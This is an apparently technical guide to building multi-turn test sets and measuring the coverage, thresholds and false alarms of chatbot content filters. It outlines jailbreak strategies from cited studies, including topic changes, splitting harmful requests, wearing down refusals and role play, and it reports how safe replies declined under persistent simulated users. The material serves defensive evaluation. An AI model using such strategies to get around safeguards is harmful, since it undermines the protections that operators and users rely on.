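If each conversation consists of an opening exchange, the filler and a final exchange, the ten versions of a case contain 2 + 3 × (5 + 11 + 22) = 116 exchanges, and the whole set contains 46,400. Three annotators who each spend two minutes on every conversation would need 400 hours in total. A pilot could use 20 cases of each kind, each in the short form and in the three versions with nine exchanges of filler, which would come to 640 conversations and 64 hours of annotation.

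The full set still contains only 200 different harms. A filter that does not recognise a particular insult will probably miss it in all ten versions, and all ten misses will have the same cause. If there is time to extend the set, it is better to write new cases before adding more versions.

### Splicing real conversations together

Real conversations are an easy source of filler. Sinha and colleagues built their sessions by taking the first two to four user turns of one conversation, with the replies, and attaching the first one to six turns of another. In a second version, they opened the new topic with a cue such as "switching gears". In a third, they placed a single shift anywhere from the second to the twentieth user turn. They never used a source conversation twice in the same session, which prevents an accidental return to an old subject. With splicing, the exact position of the topic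 change is known. They chose this method because clear topic changes are rare in public collections and annotators disagree about where they fall.

On personal chats, the cue raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B for recognising a change of topic from 0.548 to 0.774. On question-and-answer sessions, it hardly affected o3, whose F1 went from 0.973 to 0.977. A filter test should therefore contain both announced and unannounced shifts.

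Splicing works well for plain harm, because an open insult is still an insult after unrelated talk. Harm by reference is harder to splice, because the filler has to go between the context and the final exchange, and it can change what that exchange means. Suppose a user complains about Veldanian neighbours and then asks, "Are they all that noisy?" The chatbot replies, "Every one of them. They belong in a cage." If the builder inserts five exchanges about parrots before the question, the reply reads as poor advice on keeping birds. Opening the question with "Back to the neighbours" would restore the meaning, but it would also put the target in the last exchange, where a filter that reads only that exchange could find it. The wording has to point back to the neighbours without naming them, and annotators have to label the spliced conversation afresh instead of copying the original's label.

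Splicing also creates a sudden change of subject. If only the harmful conversations have one, a filter can score well by flagging such changes. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test set of 14,038 conversations that includes a precaution against this. Some of its 8,182 harmless conversations are hard negatives, written to resemble harmful ones. They contain topic shifts, become more complex as they go on, or are unusually long, but the user has no harmful aim. Twins made with the same filler and the same cut are a stronger precaution, because each one matches a specific harmful conversation.

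### Scripts and logs

Splicing produces only abrupt shifts. A person or a language model has to script a gradual drift, such as one from pets to huskies to the neighbour's huskies to the neighbour. Scripts give the builder full control over references and distance, but their authors may leave traces that reveal the label.

*SafeDream* (2026), which presents a detector meant to give early warning, illustrates the difficulty of matching harmful conversations with harmless ones. The harmful conversations came from XGuard-Train, a collection of 30,695 machine-generated dialogues with about five turns each. For each one, the researchers took the topic from the first user message and asked GPT-4o to write a harmless conversation on that topic with a similar number of turns. Three classifiers then checked every turn, and GPT-4o rewrote any conversation that one of them flagged. According to the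 paper, the two sets then differ only in the gradual loss of safety.

That claim is too strong. Different systems wrote the two halves, so a filter might tell them apart by style. The check also removes the harmless conversations that classifiers are most likely to flag by mistake, which are the most useful ones for testing false alarms. A person should read the flagged twins and keep those that are harmless.

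Logs of real conversations have neither problem, and an operator's own logs record how people use the system. A builder still needs to sample them carefully, because most conversations in public logs are short. For their WildChat sample, Sheta and colleagues dropped all single-turn conversations, then drew 740 with two or three user turns, 680 of medium length and 580 long ones to match the lengths in their harmful set. Logs also contain real attempts at misuse, so a builder cannot simply label every conversation harmless.

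Harmful conversations are rare in logs, and searching for them biases the sample. Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda of Cisco, in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, sampled 200 conversations per category that their existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it had classed as clean. They then weighted the results by how common each group is in real use. This finds ordinary violations efficiently. But if the existing system reads only one exchange at a time, it will flag very few of the conversations whose harm depends on an earlier topic. Others will be among the many conversations it classes as clean, so it is worth having people read a random sample of long sessions that cover several subjects.

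### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model told to play the user. It can respond to what the chatbot writes, which a fixed script cannot, and it can keep going for much longer than most paid annotators would. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis used simulated users to persistently make two requests that a chatbot should refuse, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about weapons. They tested three open models, each of which also played the user in its own conversations. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

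For the shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message and continued the conversation from each, which gave 2,048 paths from each starting point, and they repeated this with ten random seeds. For the longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 per model and request. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the chatbot's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

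| Safe replies (%) | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100 per cent at the first reply to 38–61 per cent at depth 11 and 15–44 per cent at depth 101. In the long conversations, Llama Guard tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer over time, while the replies continued to get worse. An input filter that judges each message alone could therefore flag fewer messages just as more replies become unsafe. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful aim indirectly.

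These figures come from two requests and three open models, so they show that such a decline can happen, not how common it is. They are not evidence about topic shifts, because the simulated user pursued one aim throughout. Repetition, length and the chatbot's earlier concessions all increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Each unsafe reply also stayed in the history and may have encouraged the next one, whereas a working output filter would have replaced it with a refusal.

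The choice of judge matters even more when testing a filter. If a builder labels conversations with Llama Guard 4 and then tests Llama Guard 4 on them with the same input, the model will score nearly perfectly no matter how many labels are wrong. A related guard model could share many of the same errors. Guard models also tend to be least reliable on long conversations, so the labels would be worst in the part of the test that matters most.

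A builder can still use the method for topic shifts by giving the simulated user a list of subjects to move through. A second run with the same list but a harmless purpose would produce the twin. The two conversations will diverge as the chatbot answers differently, so the builder will have to trim them to equal length, and people will have to label them.

### SafeDialBench

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection considered here that has a category for topic changes. It contains 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, 2,016 in Chinese and 2,037 in English, on 22 everyday and specialist subjects. Annotators played the user, and GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM replied. The annotators wrote each message in response to the last reply, following one of seven strategies for getting unsafe answers, one of them called topic change. Annotators reviewed one another's dialogues,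 and experts then checked 20 to 50 per cent of each day's work. If fewer than 95 per cent of the checked dialogues passed, the whole day's output went back for another review.

*SafeDialBench* tests chatbots rather than filters. Each of 19 chatbots received the prewritten history and produced its own replies, which a language model scored from 1 to 10. Each dialogue took the score of its lowest-scoring reply, and Cao and colleagues counted a score below 7 as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded most often against Baichuan2-7B-Chat (69.6 per cent) and least often against GPT-4o.

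The comparison of strategies covered four of the stronger chatbots. Fallacy attack, purpose reverse and role play led to harmful replies most often, and topic change and reference attack least often. The comparison did not measure how many of those replies a filter would catch, so it does not show that filters don't need to handle topic shifts. A chatbot processes the whole history before it answers, so it may detect a connection that a filter given only the last exchange cannot.

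Researchers also use the collection to test guard models. *Defensive M2S* (2026) uses 2,037 dialogues, the same number as in the English half. The collection works for measuring how many unsafe requests a filter catches, but every dialogue contains an attempt to get unsafe content. A filter that flagged everything would score perfectly, so the harmless half of a test set has to come from elsewhere. Some dialogues end with the chatbot firmly refusing. In these, an input filter should flag the user's attempt, but an output filter should let the refusal through, so one label per dialogue is not enough.

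### When length gives away the answer

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Sanjay Mishra and colleagues examined 1,800 sessions that extend CoSafe, a collection of 1,400 prompts by Yu and colleagues. Every session labelled as accumulating risk had three user messages, and every other session had one. Flagging every session with more than one user message therefore gives an AUC of 1.0, regardless of the messages' content.

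Mishra and colleagues describe the two groups as gradual and direct attacks, so the sessions with one message were negative only in the sense that their risk did not build up. If an ordinary content filter correctly flagged a direct attack, the test would count that as a false alarm.

It is easy to build a test set in which conversation length predicts the label. This happens, for example, when the harmful sessions come from long adversarial conversations and the harmless ones come from WildChat, where most conversations are a single exchange.

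Mishra and colleagues designed CRA-Bench (conversational risk accumulation) to avoid this. It contains 1,200 sessions of exactly eight user messages each. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless counterparts on the same topics. Classifying sessions by message count therefore gives an AUC of about 0.5, and classifying them by opening topic does little better. Sessions can still differ in word count, so anyone who copies the design should match that too.

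The harmful sessions form three families of equal size. In one, the user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In another, the user gradually wears down the chatbot's refusals. In the third, separate facts add up to a breach of privacy. An expanded version has 2,000 sessions and two more families. One is close to the topic-shift problem because it places a harmful request among long, harmless exchanges on several subjects. Its counterpart covers the same subjects without the request.

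The first version also had repetitive wording. A program filled a small number of sentence templates with different details, and one user message appeared 200 times. For the second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates. The most common message then appeared only 36 times, and the AUC of one trained detector fell from 0.993 to 0.829, which suggests that the detector had partly memorised the wording.

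Even matched twins can differ from the harmful sessions in ways that are unrelated to harm but affect a detector's scores. In the privacy family, the harmful sessions are about invented people, while the twins are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. Several simple detectors rated the twins as riskier. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to names, because their name-recognition software finds more of them in the twins. Their own results suggest that the cause is at least partly how far each session moved from its opening topic. The ranking got worse when they removed the signal that depends on names and improved when they removed the one that measures topic movement. The topic signal alone had an AUC of 0.000 on this family, meaning that every twin in the test portion scored as further from its starting point than every harmful session.

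Before testing any filter, a builder can score the set with crude rules that have nothing to do with harm: the number of messages, words or names, and the distance from the opening topic. If any of these rules has an AUC well above or below 0.5, the twins need more work. An AUC of 0 is as bad a leak as an AUC of 1, because a trained filter can learn the rule in reverse. It is best to check each kind of harm separately, since a leak in one can cancel out an opposite leak in another.

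Mishra and colleagues also assembled a test from conversations written by people. They combined 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe with 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection, and kept only sessions with three user messages, so length no longer distinguishes attacks from ordinary chats. But people trying to break a chatbot differ from ordinary users in what they write about and how they write, which may partly explain Qwen3Guard's AUC of 0.997 on this set.

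### Deciding what each label describes

An output filter makes a decision on each reply, so each reply in the test set needs its own label. Annotators should judge each reply using only the conversation up to that point. If they read to the end first, they may mark an early reply as harmful because of something the user revealed six exchanges later, which would not have been available to a live filter.

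The simplest rule is to label a whole session harmful if any reply is harmful, which Cao and colleagues in effect do by taking the lowest score. But this rule misses harm spread over several replies that are harmless individually, so the builder needs to label those sessions directly. The rule also makes labelling errors more likely in long sessions. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 1 per cent of harmless replies as harmful, independently for each reply. In the test set planned above, the rule would then mislabel about 2 per cent of the shortest harmless sessions, which have two replies, and about 20 per cent of the longest, which have 22 (1 − 0.99^22 ≈ 0.198).

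CRA-Bench also records the turn where the harmful pattern begins. For a plain insult, that is the reply containing it. For the taunting song, it is the request for rhymes, which nobody should flag. It is therefore useful to also label the earliest turn at which a careful reader, seeing only the conversation so far, could recognise the harm. In the song, this might be the request for the rhythm of a playground chant. A filter should not be counted as late for flagging nothing before that turn.

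Intent and content need separate labels as well. Berlin and Swanda define intent as an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content as harmful material that appears in the conversation. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread shows no harmful intent, but the summary may repeat abuse of a real person.

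| Intent | Content | Example | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The chatbot refuses to write the defamatory message | Flag | Pass |
| No | Yes | The forum summary repeats the abuse | Pass | Flag |
| Yes | Yes | The chatbot writes the defamatory message | Flag | Flag |
| No | No | The user asks what counts as harassment at work | Pass | Pass |

The right-hand columns apply if the operator wants to stop harmful requests as well as harmful replies. Some operators of consumer chatbots may act only on content, while a company might want a record of intent so that it can investigate repeated abuse. If a test set gives the request and the reply a single label, an output filter that correctly passes a refusal of a harmful request will appear to have missed harmful content.

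In the slug conversation, the reply is harmful content whatever the user meant by "And the ones next door?" The user's intent is less clear, since the question could be a nasty joke or just clumsy phrasing. With separate labels, annotators can disagree about the intent without affecting the label for the reply.

### Getting annotators to agree

For *SafeDialBench*, five experts scored a random sample of 100 dialogues and agreed 81 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the ability or type of harm they were judging. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did most of the scoring, agreed with the experts about as often. Cao and colleagues name Fleiss' kappa as their measure but report percentages, so it isn't clear whether they allowed for agreement by chance. If they didn't, the figures will look better than the kappas reported for other datasets.

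Agreement depends heavily on how precisely the policy defines the harm. Berlin and Swanda compared six definitions of each category, including those of OpenAI and Llama Guard 3, by having GPT-5.4 apply them to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety test. For hate speech, the labels differed between definitions on at most 20 conversations in 1,000. For non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to computer crime, they differed on 209 to 587 in 1,000. A score on "non-violent crime" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the labels follow.

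Berlin and Swanda's remedy is a long document for each category that lists the elements a violation requires, the steps for reaching a decision, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. To write it, they merged a public description, the annotators' workbook and the instructions inside their software, and made a ruling wherever these conflicted. When language models from different companies classify a conversation differently, they treat this as a sign that the document is ambiguous. A model drafts a correction, and a person approves, changes or rejects it.

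They tested the documents on WildChat with six language models. When given one-paragraph definitions, the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 2 to 66 conversations in 1,000. With the full documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with it on fewer than 3 in 1,000, and the largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold. GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed far more often, so a small model may not be able to follow such a long document.

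People found the documents difficult too. Three annotators and three language models applied the same documents to the HarmBench conversations and judged the user's intent:

| Conversations without a unanimous verdict (%) | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1 | 8.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the models. Some annotators put a conversation only in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when it belonged in both. Others reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the required steps. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category easily prevents the first error. Benign twins can help expose the second, because they contain much the same alarming words as the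 harmful version.

This is good evidence that detailed definitions make labels more consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Three models could all fail to connect a reply with something the user said two topics earlier, and still agree on the label. The conversations offered few chances to test for this, since HarmBench consists mainly of single requests and most WildChat conversations are very short. A disagreement rate below 3 in 1,000 also doesn't guarantee agreement on the hard cases. If only 5 conversations in 1,000 are harmful, the models could disagree about half of them.

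A builder could have two or more models from different companies label every conversation, excluding the filter being tested and any closely related models. People would then settle the disagreements and add each ruling to the policy. They should also read a random sample of the cases where the models agree, especially those where the context is furthest from the reply. The builder knows what was planted in each conversation, so if every model labels a planted insult "harmless", either the models missed it or the case does not work as written. A person can usually tell which by reading the conversation.

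## Measuring coverage and setting the threshold

Once people have labelled the test conversations, an engineer runs the filter on them and counts its mistakes. The result depends on whether the engineer counts replies or sessions, which harmless conversations the test set includes, and what threshold the filter uses. Two engineers can therefore test the same filter correctly and publish very different figures.

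### Counting replies and counting sessions

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Recall per reply | Harmful replies flagged / all harmful replies |
| False-alarm rate per reply | Harmless replies flagged / all harmless replies |
| Recall per session | Harmful sessions with at least one flag / all harmful sessions |
| False-alarm rate per session | Harmless sessions with at least one flag / all harmless sessions |

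The session measures follow an any-turn rule, under which a flag on any turn counts as a flag on the whole session. This suits an operator who ends a chat or sends it to a reviewer at the first flag. However, a harmful session can count as caught because of a false flag. For example, if a filter flags harmless advice about slug pellets in the third reply but passes an insult in the thirtieth, the session still counts as caught. An engineer should therefore also report recall on individual harmful replies. When replies are harmful only in combination, there is no individual harmful reply to count, so only the session measure applies.

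High session recall can also be worthless. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that one classifier caught every harmful conversation under the any-turn rule but also flagged every harmless one. Its accuracy was still 63.4 per cent, because that was the percentage of conversations in the set that were harmful.

The definition of a harmful session also matters. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* notes that some datasets count any attempt to get harmful content, while others count only successful attempts. Recall measured on one kind of dataset is not a substitute for recall measured on the other.

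### AUROC

AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a harmful session scores higher than a harmless one, with a tie counting as half. If the filter scores each reply separately, the session's score is usually its highest reply score. AUROC needs no threshold and does not change with the share of harmful sessions in the set, so it is convenient for comparing filters.

An operator needs a threshold, though, and usually one that allows few false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of harmless sessions score above every harmful session, and the other 95 per cent score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent, but at any false-alarm rate below 5 per cent the filter catches no harmful sessions.

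A detector with a perfect AUROC can still perform badly at its chosen threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that one version of its detector ranked every harmful test session above every harmless one, for an AUROC of 1.000, but also flagged every harmless session at the threshold chosen on separate sessions. Its scores were all close to the maximum, so a threshold slightly too low classified every session as harmful.

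### Turns to detection

Turns to detection is the number of turns from the earliest point where a careful reader could recognise the harm to the filter's first flag at or after that point. It is zero if the filter flags the conversation on that same turn. A flag before that point is a false alarm, even if the session later turns harmful.

Publications differ on whether a larger number means an earlier or a later alert. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) studies models that predict whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack. It uses the "horizon", the number of comments between the model's alert and the attack, so a larger number means an earlier alert. *Stateful Guardrails* has a measure called time-to-detect, but the values in its table are the number of turns remaining when the score first crosses the threshold, so a larger number is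 better there too.

The horizon is an average over the attacks that the model predicted, so a filter that catches only the easiest cases can look fast. Reporting the share of cases caught over time is more informative, for example 60 per cent at once, 70 per cent within two exchanges and 75 per cent by the end.

Earlier alerts tend to bring more false alarms. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 prediction models on Reddit discussions. CRAFT gave the earliest alerts, on average 4.7 comments before the attack, but wrongly flagged 55.5 per cent of the discussions that stayed civil. The other twelve averaged 3.9 to 4.4 comments and wrongly flagged 33.2 to 39.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues gave the same task to nine volunteers, who in their second round wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent, against 36.2 per cent for the best model on the same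 discussions, but waited longer and missed more of the attacks. Predicting an attack is harder than recognising one, so a content filter should do better than these figures, but it faces the same trade-off.

Some systems can withdraw an alert when later turns show that it was unnecessary. Tran and colleagues score this ability as

recovery = (correct withdrawals − incorrect withdrawals) / number of conversations

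Withdrawing an alarm is incorrect if the attack then happens. The 13 models scored between 0.4 and 4.9 percentage points. CRAFT scored highest, perhaps partly because it had the most false alarms to withdraw.

### Coverage by kind of miss and by distance

A single coverage figure depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a test set contains 900 cases of plain harm, of which the filter catches 864, and 100 cases of harm by reference, of which it catches 30. Overall coverage is 89.4 per cent. With equal numbers of the two kinds, the same filter would score 63 per cent. Neither figure shows that the filter misses 70 per cent of the cases of harm by reference, so each kind of case needs its own figure.

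Coverage should also be reported by distance, which is the number of exchanges between the topic shift and the harmful reply. A filter that reads only the last five exchanges might catch 80 per cent of references three exchanges after a shift and none after nine or twenty. The average of 27 per cent doesn't describe its performance at any of these distances. With separate figures, the operator can see how long a conversation can get before the filter stops being useful.

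Splitting the results means that each figure is based on few cases. With 50 cases and a coverage of 80 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 11 points either way. Pooling the nine longer versions of each case gives 450 conversations and an apparent margin of 3.7 points. But if the filter catches or misses all nine versions of a case together, the real margin is still about 11 points.

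*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating these errors, reports that they can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Resampling is a simple alternative to the formulas. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. For a filter test, the engineer would draw 50 cases at random, allowing repeats, keep every version of each case drawn, and recalculate the coverage. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives the margin.

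### Testing the effect of a topic shift

To measure the effect of a topic shift, the engineer compares two equally long versions of the same harmful case, one with a shift and one without. In an invented example with 100 such pairs, the filter catches 90 of the harmful replies without a shift and 74 of those with one.

| | Caught with the shift | Missed with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without the shift | 72 | 18 |
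| Missed without the shift | 2 | 8 |

The shift made the filter lose 18 catches and gain 2. The other 80 cases came out the same both times, so they contain no evidence about the direction of the effect. If the shift made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the 20 changed results would split roughly ten and ten. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one, where b is the number lost and c the number gained:

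(b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 2)² / (18 + 2) = 256 / 20 = 12.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 12.8 less than once in 2,000 tests, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

The test does not measure the size of the drop, which is 16 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 24. It also assumes that pairs are independent, so an engineer with several pairs per case should use one pair from each case or resample whole cases. When b + c is much smaller than 20, an exact binomial test is safer.

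A significant result does not identify the cause, but the benign twins can help. If the filter flags 10 of the 100 twins without a shift and only 2 with one, the shift has lowered the scores of harmful and harmless conversations alike, and a lower threshold for conversations with a shift might restore most of the catches. If the filter flags 10 twins both times, a lower threshold would recover catches only by causing more false alarms.

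### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per reply sounds low. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless session with 40 replies would be

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 0.18

About 18 per cent of harmless sessions with 40 replies would contain a false alarm, compared with 5 per cent of those with ten. To keep the rate for 40-reply sessions at 1 per cent, the filter could wrongly flag only about one reply in 4,000.

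False alarms are rarely independent, because replies in one session share a subject, a user and often a history that the filter rereads for each reply. Suppose all of them occur in the 5 per cent of sessions that discuss pest control, where the filter wrongly flags each reply with probability 0.1. The false-alarm rate per reply is still 0.5 per cent, but the filter now flags only 4.9 per cent of all sessions, which is nearly every session about pest control.

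Both examples have 20 false alarms per 100 sessions. When the alarms are independent, they are spread over many users, but when they cluster, each gardener gets about four. The share of sessions affected could be as low as 0.5 per cent, if the filter flags either every reply in a session or none. It cannot exceed 20 per cent, so the figure for independence is close to the worst case. An engineer should count flagged sessions directly, because the rate per reply doesn't determine the rate per session.

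### When harmful sessions are rare

Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 80 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 2,078 flags are correct, or about 4 per cent. In general, with a share π of harmful sessions, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

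share of flags that are correct = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This share is the filter's precision. On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 98 per cent and an F1 of 0.88, but in use its F1 would be about 0.07. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08 per cent for half of the filter's flags to be correct in use.

The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare events. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that look for made-up references in academic papers. When 2 per cent of references are made up, only 4.0 per cent of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash finds fewer made-up references, but 9.3 per cent of its flags are correct because it raises far fewer false alarms.

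Some kinds of harm may be even rarer than one in 1,000. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched chat logs with word lists, which flagged insults in 0.086 per cent of user messages, threats in 0.023 per cent and hate in 0.010 per cent. These rates are rough, because word lists miss implicit abuse and flag some innocent text.

Tests made up of suspicious material hide over-flagging. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), nearly all the models flagged more than 90 per cent of posts that moderators had acted on. On random posts, human annotators flagged 2.4 per cent, while four of the models flagged between 33 and 55 per cent when their instructions included a certain kind of example. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6 per cent.

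Whether many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares models by

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. On about 1,400 single-turn items, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 18.6 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 8.7 per cent of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 9.8 per cent and missed 54.1 per cent. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts and equal costs, Qwen is clearly better. With one harmful text in 1,000, a miss would have to cost about 194 times as much as a false alarm before Qwen became the better choice. That ratio might be reasonable for a filter that looks for signs of suicide risk, but hardly for one that looks for rude remarks.

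### Setting the threshold

An operator can first set a limit on false alarms, such as 1 per cent of harmless sessions, and then find the lowest threshold that stays within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains that it maximises detection while keeping the false-alarm probability below a preset level.

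This step needs harmless sessions from the operator's own service, both short and long, with and without topic shifts, and labelled harmful sessions of each kind. When the engineer splits the data, all versions of a case and its twin must stay in the same part, so that none of them reappears in the final check.

The engineer takes the highest reply score in each of 2,000 harmless sessions and sets the threshold so that only 20 sessions, or 1 per cent, exceed it. But a threshold set this way has a true false-alarm rate above 1 per cent about half the time. Letting only 12 sessions exceed it lowers that risk to less than 5 per cent. The engineer then runs the filter on the harmful sessions to measure how many it catches at the chosen threshold.

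A small set of harmless examples cannot show that a filter meets a strict limit on false alarms. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.42 per cent, based on one false alarm among 238 harmless items. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 per cent. Showing that a filter's rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 harmless sessions, even if it raises no false alarms in them.

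Choosing a threshold only to reach a target recall can produce too many false alarms. Mishra and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 90 per cent of harmful sessions in their validation data. At that setting, their simplest combined score flagged two thirds of the harmless twins in the first version of their test. The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless sessions are used. On the paraphrased version, one of their trained detectors flagged 17.5 per cent of the twins but none of the ordinary ShareGPT conversations at the same threshold. A report should give both rates, because the ordinary conversations better indicate how often the filter would interrupt users, while the twins better indicate whether it detects harm or merely a sensitive topic.

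Engineers also should not read a model's scores as literal probabilities. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the comparison were overconfident, so a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. A simple correction made the scores more accurate as probabilities but left their order unchanged, so it makes a threshold easier to interpret but does not improve recall at a given false-alarm rate.

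### Checking it on unseen topics

The final check covers topics that were not used to train the filter or set the threshold. If the filter was trained on arguments between neighbours and complaints about colleagues, the check might use sport, cooking and medical appointments, with new harmful cases and new twins.

Performance can collapse at this stage. Mishra and colleagues trained their detector and set its threshold on two of their three families of harm, then tested it on the third. When the third family was the gradual wearing-down of refusals, the detector scored every harmful session above every harmless one and raised no false alarms. When it was the build-up of private facts, every harmless session scored above every harmful one, and the detector flagged all the harmless sessions. This test is harder than testing on a new topic because the kind of harm was also new, but results on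 the standard test split did not reveal the failure.

A new topic can also expose a mismatch between the filter's policy and the service. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three filters on 258 therapy conversations. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2 per cent of the material, Google's ShieldGemma 1 per cent and Llama Guard 3 28 per cent. About 90 per cent of Llama Guard's flags were in its category for specialised advice, which therapists routinely give. A therapy service can fix this by changing the policy or switching off the category, rather than by raising the threshold, which would also weaken the filter against real harm.

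If the filter fails the check, the engineer can adjust it, but the sessions used for the check then become development data, so the next check needs new sessions.

### What a standard score certifies

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 samples from four datasets: RealToxicityPrompts (67,521 samples), BeaverTails (11,553), StrongREJECT (154) and HarmBench (103). It ranked the models by recall, on the grounds that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from its published recall and precision.

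| | Recall (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4B) | 84.0 | 46 | 75.6 |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 77.3 | 31 | 76.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3 | 11 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 24.9 | 7 | 38.0 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 100 | 70.7 |

Qwen Guard had the best recall, 83.97 per cent, but it also flagged nearly half of the safe samples. The more conservative models missed far more unsafe samples, up to 75 per cent for GPT-OSS Safeguard. Because 54.7 per cent of the samples were unsafe, a program that flagged everything would have ranked first on recall, with 100 per cent, and had a higher F1 than eight of the 14 models.

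Qwen Guard's rank also depends on how its "controversial" verdicts are counted. Harsh and colleagues counted them as unsafe, as in Qwen Guard's strict mode. In loose mode, its recall would have been 46.75 per cent, and it would have ranked tenth.

Some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what is harmful. The toxicity scorer Perspective API labelled the RealToxicityPrompts samples, and a score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises the unsafe share of the whole set from 54.7 to 90.6 per cent and reduces Qwen Guard's recall to 71.2 per cent. The toxicity score also averages each prompt with its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts, so some labels may depend on text the models never received. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught 83.7 per cent of harmful texts in short inputs, which shows how much recall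 depends on the material and the policy.

All the harmless samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, so the comparison cannot measure how often a model flags harmless text that resembles the harmful material in the other three datasets. The comparison also contains no conversations, so a good score is evidence that a model recognises plain harm in single English prompts, as these datasets define it, but not that it can handle topic shifts, references to earlier turns or long sessions. The comparison is still useful for ruling filters out. GPT-OSS Safeguard missed 63.5 per cent of the violent samples in this set-up, and an operator who found a similar result on their own policy would have little reason to test the filter on longer conversations.

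A combined score from a developer can be just as misleading. *Exstill* (2026) compares its own guard models with four public ones on 72,229 items. Its larger model is within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on every overall score, but flags less than half as much harmless content. The F1 scores also use whichever of two readings of "controversial" gives the better result on each benchmark. An operator has to choose one reading before knowing what users will write, and so might not achieve those scores.

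### What a coverage report must state

- The filter's version, policy, instructions and threshold, and how much of the conversation it read.
- What counts as a harmful reply and a harmful session, who labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed.
- Recall per reply and per session for each kind of miss, with the number of separate cases.
- Recall with and without a topic shift on paired cases, and at each distance from the shift.
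- The false-alarm rate per session, by session length, on ordinary conversations and on benign twins.
- Turns to detection, with the share of cases that the filter never caught.
- Margins of error that treat all versions of a case as one cluster.
- How the engineer chose the threshold, and the results on topics that played no part in the choice.
- The share of flags that would be correct at the operator's own estimate of how rare harm is.

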